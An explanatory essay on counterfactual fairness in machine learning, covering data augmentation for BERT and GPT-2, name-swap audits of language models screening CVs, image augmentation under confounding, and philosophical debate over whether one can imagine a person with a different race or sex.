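The table shows results for two older models, BERT and GPT-2. The stereotype score is the percentage of test items on which a model gives a higher probability to a stereotypical phrase than to an anti-stereotypical one, so 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage on which it gives a higher probability to a meaningful phrase than to a meaningless one.

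| Training | Stereotype score, BERT | Stereotype score, GPT-2 | Language score, BERT | Language score, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original model | 59.95 | 63.17 | 79.87 | 77.46 |
| word swapping | 58.55 | 57.34 | 68.41 | 69.61 |
| Context-CDA | 57.75 | 56.13 | 78.67 | 75.25 |

Context-CDA recovered most of what word swapping lost on the language scores, but it improved the stereotype scores by only about one point more than word swapping did. On a second stereotype benchmark, it did better than word swapping for BERT and slightly worse for GPT-2.

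The advantage mostly disappeared on practical tasks. Parihar and colleagues trained both models further on three tasks, including predicting people's occupations from their biographies, and measured the differences in the results between men and women. In five of the six comparisons, Context-CDA did about as well as plain word swapping. It was better only for BERT on a test of sentence similarity.

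Training on poor copies can also make a model less accurate. *Macro* (2026) tested augmentation on topic classification, where the edits change a text's topic instead of anyone's identity. Adding copies from one existing generator lowered accuracy on both test datasets, by 0.8% and 2.2%, while adding copies from the paper's own generator raised it on both.

### Letting a language model decide what else to change

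A language model that rewrites a whole sentence or CV could in principle change the women's college and the career break too, but it may also make changes that nobody asked for. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, gave several models 30 anonymous job-seeker profiles and asked for a German CV from each, under 40 different names. They then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple classifier using only word frequencies could still reliably tell CVs written for male names from those written for female names. The clues were subtle, such as which of two equivalent gender-neutral words the model picked. CVs written for German and Turkish names were much harder to tell apart.

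The profiles were identical, so these differences came from how the models write about men and women. They don't show how Laura's life would have differed if she had been a man. If an employer asked one of these models for Liam's CV, the result would probably mix both kinds of difference, and the employer would have no way to separate them.

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, by Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), uses a narrower edit. Claude Opus changes the gender in a biography and is supposed to leave everything about the person's work unchanged. The method then averages a classifier's predictions for the original and edited versions, without retraining the classifier.

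Matton and colleagues trained six models to tell attorneys from paralegals, using biographies in which gender matched occupation 95% of the time. They then tested the models on 582 biographies in which the pattern was reversed. The table shows how often the models rank a random attorney and a random paralegal in the right order, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Original biography only | Average of both versions |
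|---|---|---|
| trained on the biographies and the labels | 0.271 | 0.913 |
| trained on the labels only | 0.378 | 0.945 |
| no extra training | 0.762 | 0.792 |

The first two gains are very large, about the same as those from retraining on balanced data. They show that swapping works well against a strong false association that the researchers introduced. The third row is closer to what an employer with an off-the-shelf model could expect.

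The theory behind the method assumes that gender has no effect on the work-related content of a biography once we know the person's occupation. If law firms steer women towards family law, that assumption is false. The edited biography would describe a man in family law, and a classifier that undervalued family lawyers would give both versions the same low score.

### Generated images

Image generators have trouble separating features that usually occur together. If most of the blond people in the training photographs are women, a generator may not learn to change hair colour without also changing the face. *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for correlations that come from hidden common causes.

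In one causal graph, separate features such as shape and colour combine to make an image. The features don't affect one another, so any correlation between them comes from a confounder. Editing helps only if it breaks that correlation. CutMix, a standard technique that pastes together patches of different images, doesn't break it, because each patch keeps its original combination of features.

Reddy and colleagues change only the feature that determines the label. For a hair-colour classifier, they generate the same kind of face with a different hair colour and change the label to match. The copies discussed so far instead change the protected attribute and keep the label.

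They tested this on handwritten digits and celebrity photographs. In the training images, each digit appeared in its own colour on its own background colour 95% of the time. They chose the training photographs so that two thirds of the women but only a quarter of the men were blond. The test images did not have these patterns.

| Training data | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, hair colour |
|---|---|---|
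| original images | 50.1% | 91.2% |
| with CutMix | 32.0% | 91.1% |
| with a generator that changes every feature | 47.5% | 72.9% |
| with their method, using a GAN | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| with their method, using a diffusion model | 73.8% | 94.7% |

The last two rows use the same causal correction but different types of image generator. With the weaker generator, the classifier did worse than with no augmentation, so a sound causal analysis was not enough to make augmentation help.

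To apply the correction, someone also has to accept the graph and know which feature determines the label. The generators need some training images without the misleading pattern, and finding those requires knowing what the pattern is.

The assumption that features don't affect one another is more plausible for coloured digits than for people. Suppose more women than men dye their hair blond because of social expectations. Sex then affects hair colour, so the counterfactual copy of a blond woman might be a dark-haired man. An image editor that followed Reddy and colleagues' graph would keep the hair blond, because the graph assumes that sex doesn't affect hair colour.

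### Name-swap audits

Employers increasingly use language models to screen CVs, and researchers audit these models by changing the name on a CV and seeing whether the decision changes. This measures something different from counterfactual fairness. Suppose that, because of career breaks, every woman has two fewer years of experience than she would have had as a man. The table shows how two scoring rules would treat a woman if we changed only her name, and if we changed everything that her sex affected.

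| Score | Change after a name swap | Change in the full counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| years of experience | 0 | +2 |
| years of experience, plus 2 for women | −2 | 0 |

The first rule passes a name-swap audit but is counterfactually unfair, while the second is counterfactually fair but fails the audit. The audit shows whether a model reacts to a signal of group membership when the rest of the CV stays the same. The US appeals court asked a similar question about employers, and a model that fails the audit has a real problem under that standard. But passing doesn't show that the model is fair to someone whose education and career would have been different in another group.

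In the largest recent audit, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, to decide whether applicants for real entry-level jobs should get a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The gap in the table is the interview rate for white names minus the rate for Black names. The last column, calculated from their counts, is the share of pairs in which only one applicant got an interview.

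| Model | Gap, in percentage points | Pairs with different decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | 11.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 7.4% |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, was the only one that significantly favoured white names. The others favoured Black names or showed no significant gap. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, and ten of the twelve other models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

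A small average gap can hide many changed decisions. GPT-oss-120b had almost no gap because the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out, yet it treated the two applicants differently in more than a tenth of the pairs, twice as often as GPT-3.5-turbo. We can't tell how many of these changes were due to race, because any change of name might change a borderline decision, and the audit did not compare pairs of names from the same group.

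The result can also depend on the rest of the prompt, so a model that passes a test with one prompt may fail with the prompt an employer uses. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no gap in simple tests where models were told not to discriminate. They then added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written explanations never mentioned race or gender.

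Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points by finding the directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to race and gender, and setting every applicant to the midpoint along each. This worked even when the only clue was membership of a college's alumni network. But it is a thorough form of fairness through unawareness, so the model cannot use gender to add back the two years in the second scoring rule.

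Removing names from a CV doesn't remove other clues to ethnicity and gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies to 100 nameless CVs for jobs in Singapore. The 18 models they tested could infer ethnicity and gender almost perfectly, using languages for ethnicity and hobbies and activities for gender. The models also tended to favour details associated with Chinese and white men.

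Calling this bias requires assuming that the added details are irrelevant to the job. Tan and colleagues left out jobs that required a particular language and checked whether the details were relevant to the occupation. An auditor looking at other jobs would have to make that judgement again, since membership of a robotics club may be good evidence about a trainee engineer.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, make the judgement an explicit first step. For each job, they divide a candidate's attributes into relevant and irrelevant ones, and require a model to treat two candidates as equal if their relevant attributes are the same. Many models failed to do so reliably. But years of experience count as relevant, whatever the reason a candidate has fewer, so a screener that rejected Laura because of her two missing years would pass this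 test.

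## Does it make sense to imagine a person with a different race or sex?

Every counterfactual copy so far, from Bob as an immigrant to Laura as a man, assumes that a person's nationality, race or sex could have been different while something about the person stayed the same. Some legal scholars and philosophers think this assumption is confused for race or sex. If they are right, better data would not help, because there would be no correct copy to estimate.

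### What would have to stay the same?

To create a counterfactual copy of a person, we change the race node of a causal graph but must keep the person's background variables and every other equation the same. Keeping the other equations the same assumes modularity, which means that race and its effects are separate things.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that sex and race violate modularity, and compare these categories to religion. Attending Sunday Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what being Catholic consists of. A graph could have arrows to them from being Catholic, but the relation is constitutive, not causal like that between a thrown rock and a window breaking. In the same way, they think the expectation that men do mathematics and women don't is part of what sex is as a social category. The Berkeley graph,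 with its arrow from sex to department, presents this expectation as a separate effect.

They also ask why an arrow from sex to admission is troubling at all. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it isn't wrong in the same way as rejecting women, because earlobes have no social meaning. If schools and families steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would become discrimination like that against women. On this view, an analyst who isolates the "direct effect of sex" removes the social meaning that makes rejecting women discriminatory.

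Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, applies the objection to individuals. In a 1984 television sketch, the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white makeup, and a bank lends him $50,000 without collateral. The makeup changes only the signs of race. A white Eddie Murphy would differ in more than these signs, because living as a Black man in the United States has shaped every aspect of him. She calls it nonsensical to ask someone to be exactly the same person except for race.

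Counterfactual fairness doesn't require "otherwise identical" people, because it lets schooling and income change along with race. Her complaint therefore applies more to attribute flipping than to the criterion from Kusner and colleagues. The harder problem is that if race has shaped a person since before birth, it is difficult to name any background variable that matters for grades or loans and that race has not affected.

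Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by elimination. They consider three views of race:

- Biological essentialists think that inherited physical traits divide people into races.
- Sceptics think that races do not exist, which leaves nothing to change.
- Social constructivists think that history and power created racial categories. Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that anyone can vary race on this view without losing sight of the injustice that gives the category its point.

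That leaves essentialism, which they reject as scientifically outdated.

The elimination is too quick, because the objection to modularity depends on what philosophers call a "thick" view of race, which not all constructivists hold. On that view, being Black or white partly consists in social facts such as schooling and income. On a "thin" view, society sorts people by appearance and ancestry and then treats them differently, so schooling and income are effects of race, as the graph implies.

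### Impossible to change, or impossible to separate?

An older objection is that nobody can change a person's race or sex in an experiment. The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin stated the underlying principle as "no causation without manipulation". When a police officer stops a driver, no procedure could change the driver's race, so on this principle race cannot be a cause of what happens next.

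Kohler-Hausmann thinks this debate has been framed wrongly. Practical limits are not a reason to reject a counterfactual. For example, researchers can't order people to smoke, but they can still estimate the effects of smoking. Judea Pearl's definition of a cause requires only that the effect dep ​end on it. *Causal inference*, an epidemiology article, notes that under this definition states such as ethnicity and sex count as causes, as high cholesterol does.

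Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour defended the same conclusion in their 2014 commentary "Race and Sex Are Causes". Kusner and colleagues cite it when they argue that unfairness is real because plausible causal chains lead from race to outcomes, even if nobody could manipulate them.

This defence establishes less than counterfactual fairness needs. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* calls the dispute over whether race is a cause "something of a storm in a teacup". It would be strange to deny that race can cause disease, but the article advises more care with a claim that a group would have had a 20% lower risk if its members had been of another race. A counterfactual copy involves this riskier kind of numerical claim, and about one person rather than a group.

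Kohler-Hausmann objects that we cannot separate race from the rest of a person's life. She compares imagining someone with a different race to asking how many people would have taken the Washington metro on 20 January 2017 if Hillary Clinton had been inaugurated that day. We can't change who took the oath and leave the election as it was. Likewise, to imagine a Black man as white at age 23, we have to either change much of what happened to him before then or imagine a white man with a Black man's past.

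### Saying what to change

Kusner and colleagues reply that an intervention on race is shorthand for many narrower interventions. Each might be possible on its own, even if nobody could carry out all of them together. This answers the older objection, but it also means that the modeller has to list the interventions that "race" stands for.

The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow describe race as a "bundle of sticks" and suggest changing one stick, such as a name, a neighbourhood or a dialect. Kohler-Hausmann objects that the sticks get their meaning from the bundle, so changing one may alter the effect of the others. For example, if researchers sent employers in a city a very large number of applications from people called Jamal, those employers might start to read the name differently.

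This objection is strongest against changes to a whole society. One proposal is to define the effect of race on health as the gap that would remain if Black families had the same incomes and neighbourhoods as white families. Kohler-Hausmann points out that race might no longer affect health in the same way in a society that different. But a counterfactual copy changes one person and leaves society as it is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that we can imagine a single Catholic who never goes to Mass. Similarly, imagining one loan applicant with another race doesn't change what race means.

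Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, accept the thick view of race and still defend causal models. They use a detailed model containing the parts of race, such as name, ancestry and schooling, and a separate, simpler model containing race itself. A rule assigns a race to each combination of details. Changing race then means changing the details until the rule assigns a different race.

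There are usually many ways to imagine a person with a different race or sex. Mossé and colleagues use the example of a bird that pecks at anything red to explain when that matters. Turning a red object blue could mean changing crimson to cyan or scarlet to turquoise. The bird stops pecking either way, so the question "what if the object had been blue?" has one answer. With race, the answer may depend on what is changed. Replacing Harvard on a CV with Howard, a historically Black university, may affect an employer differently from replacing Greg with Jamal. So whether race has a single effect on a decision is largely an empirical question, and for many decisions it probably doesn't.

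### One applicant at four moments

A modeller also has to say when the change happens. Kasirzadeh and Smart describe Nora, a Latina woman who earns $40,000 and is refused a loan. Suppose the lender's model uses only income and approves anyone who earns at least $50,000. Suppose also that everyone agrees on how race has affected her income:

- Discrimination against earlier generations left her parents with less savings, which lowered her income by $8,000.
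- Her treatment between birth and the age of 11, mainly at primary school, lowered it by $4,000.
- Her treatment since then, at secondary school, at university and at work, lowered it by $8,000.

| When her race changes | What can differ in the copy | Income | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| at the loan decision | only the race the lender perceives | $40,000 | refused |
| at age 11 | later schooling, jobs and income | $48,000 | refused |
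| at birth | primary school results as well | $52,000 | approved |
| before her parents' lifetimes | her parents' savings as well | $60,000 | approved |

The model is fair to Nora if we imagine her race changing at the time of the decision or at age 11, but unfair if we imagine it changing before age 11. The verdicts differ even though no one disputes the facts or the equations.

The date of the change also determines which features are descendants of race. Her primary school results are descendants if the change happens at birth but not if it happens at age 11, so a lender that chose the later date could use them under Lemma 1. Her parents' savings are a descendant only in the last row.

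The last two rows show why a change of race is harder to imagine than a change of sex. Brothers and sisters grow up with the same parents, so imagining that Nora had been born a boy doesn't change her family's savings. Race at birth is correlated with such family circumstances, and Fawkes and colleagues find it unclear whether a counterfactual should correct for them. Adding the mother's race to the protected attributes, as Kusner and colleagues suggest, only raises the same problem one generation earlier. And if Nora's copy has ancestors with different lives, it isn't obvious in what sense the copy is still Nora.

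### Changing only what the decision-maker perceives

The first row of the table follows a proposal by James Greiner and Donald Rubin. They study the effect of perceived race on the decision-maker, so the imagined change happens when the decision-maker first learns or guesses an applicant's race, and everything earlier stays fixed. Name-swap audits of CV screening use the same approach.

The timing can matter in court. The US Department of Justice accused a North Carolina sheriff's office of targeting Latino drivers, and the department's expert analysed 20,059 traffic stop forms. The judge, who ruled against the department in 2015, objected that the analysis did not account for factors such as drivers' reactions to the police. Kohler-Hausmann points out that a driver reacts after the officer has seen them, so the officer's prejudice may already have affected the reaction or how the officer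 recorded it. Under Greiner and Rubin's approach, the expert should not hold the reaction fixed.

Greiner and Rubin say their approach depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". That may be reasonable for a single lender. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) warn that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with racial discrimination, so their studies could discredit claims in court.

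Perceived and actual race can also differ. If a lender refuses a white applicant because it mistakes her for Latina, her perceived race caused the refusal, not her actual race. If it mistakes Nora for white, her perceived race doesn't harm her, but her income is still $20,000 lower than in the last row.

The original objection also applies to the perception of race. Kusner and colleagues mention "race perception" as one aspect of race that experiments can change. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people do not agree on what they are perceiving. Mossé and colleagues add that an employer who thinks an applicant is Black may also interpret the same university or job history differently.

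The intervention is clear, at least for a trained model. A loan model receives information about race only through its inputs, so changing perceived race means changing the recorded attribute, which is attribute flipping. Nora's lender doesn't record race, so its model passes this test automatically.

### Why experts draw different graphs

People sometimes disagree about a causal model because different graphs are equivalent, and more knowledge can sometimes help them choose between the graphs. Disagreements about whether it makes sense to imagine a person with a different race or sex would remain even if everybody knew everything about the people in the data.

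In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the US Supreme Court considered the case of a man whose employer had fired him for being gay. The majority reasoned that the employer would not have fired a woman who was attracted to men, so the man's sex made the difference. The dissenters, as Mossé and colleagues describe them, replied that the employer would have fired a woman who was attracted to women.

Both sides agreed about what the employer did, but their causal models differ. Let A be an employee's sex and O the sex they are attracted to, and let H be 1 if the two are the same and 0 otherwise. Both sides imagined changing A, but the majority held O fixed, which changes H, while the dissenters held H fixed, which changes O. H is therefore a descendant of A in the majority's graph, and O is a descendant of A in the dissenters' graph. No employee data could show which graph is right, because A and either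 of the other two variables determine the third.

Lily Hu gives an example about schools, which Jessica (2023), in *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML*, quotes. Jamal is a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black school. His white counterpart might be

- a student at the same school with the same 3.7;
- a student at the same school with 3.9, after correcting for the gap between Black and white students there;
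- a student at a mostly white school nearby with 3.82, after correcting for the national gap.

Hu's example works equally well with invented schools, though a reader of the blog objected that neither of the real schools she names fits her description. Two experts could agree that the gap is 0.2 at the school and 0.12 nationally and still choose different counterparts for Jamal, because one thinks his race affected which school he attended and the other doesn't.

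Academic background also affects which causal graph people draw. *Relative impact of genetic ancestry and neighborhood socioeconomic status on all-cause mortality*, a study of people who identify as African American, presents one graph based on biomedical theory and another based on social science before analysing the mortality data.

### Which objections defeat the criterion?

The fact that no one can change a person's race in practice does not make it senseless to imagine that person with a different race. On the thick view, race consists of its parts, so a causal graph should not represent race and those parts as separate nodes. A modeller can fix this by specifying which parts to change and when the change happens. Kasirzadeh and Smart recommend that modellers state these choices, say whom they consulted about what race is, and explain why everything else about the person stays fixed.

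Auditors need those reasons because the more a modeller holds fixed, the less discrimination they can find. Kohler-Hausmann describes 18 New York cases in which federal agents recruited people for fake robberies. None of the 95 defendants was white. In one of the cases, for which she wrote an expert report, the judge refused even to order the government to hand over records, partly because the defendants had not identified a white person who told an informant about robbing drug dealers and was then left alone by the agents.

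The earlobe argument refutes a different claim, that a causal effect is enough to define discrimination. Kusner and colleagues don't rely on that claim, since they let whoever applies the criterion choose the protected attributes.

The objection that the changed person would be someone else is strongest when the change happens very early. If Nora's race changes at the loan decision, we can still identify her by her whole history. If it changes before her parents' lifetimes, almost nothing is left to identify her by, and a modeller who matches her with a white applicant of the same rank is following a convention. A lender could defend that convention as a fair way to treat people from unequal groups, but not as a finding about what would have happened to Nora.

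Anyone who makes counterfactual copies for training data also has to choose when the person's race or sex changes, even if they never say so. If a lender adjusts Nora's degree and income but leaves her primary school results unchanged, it in effect assumes that her race changed at about the age of 11.
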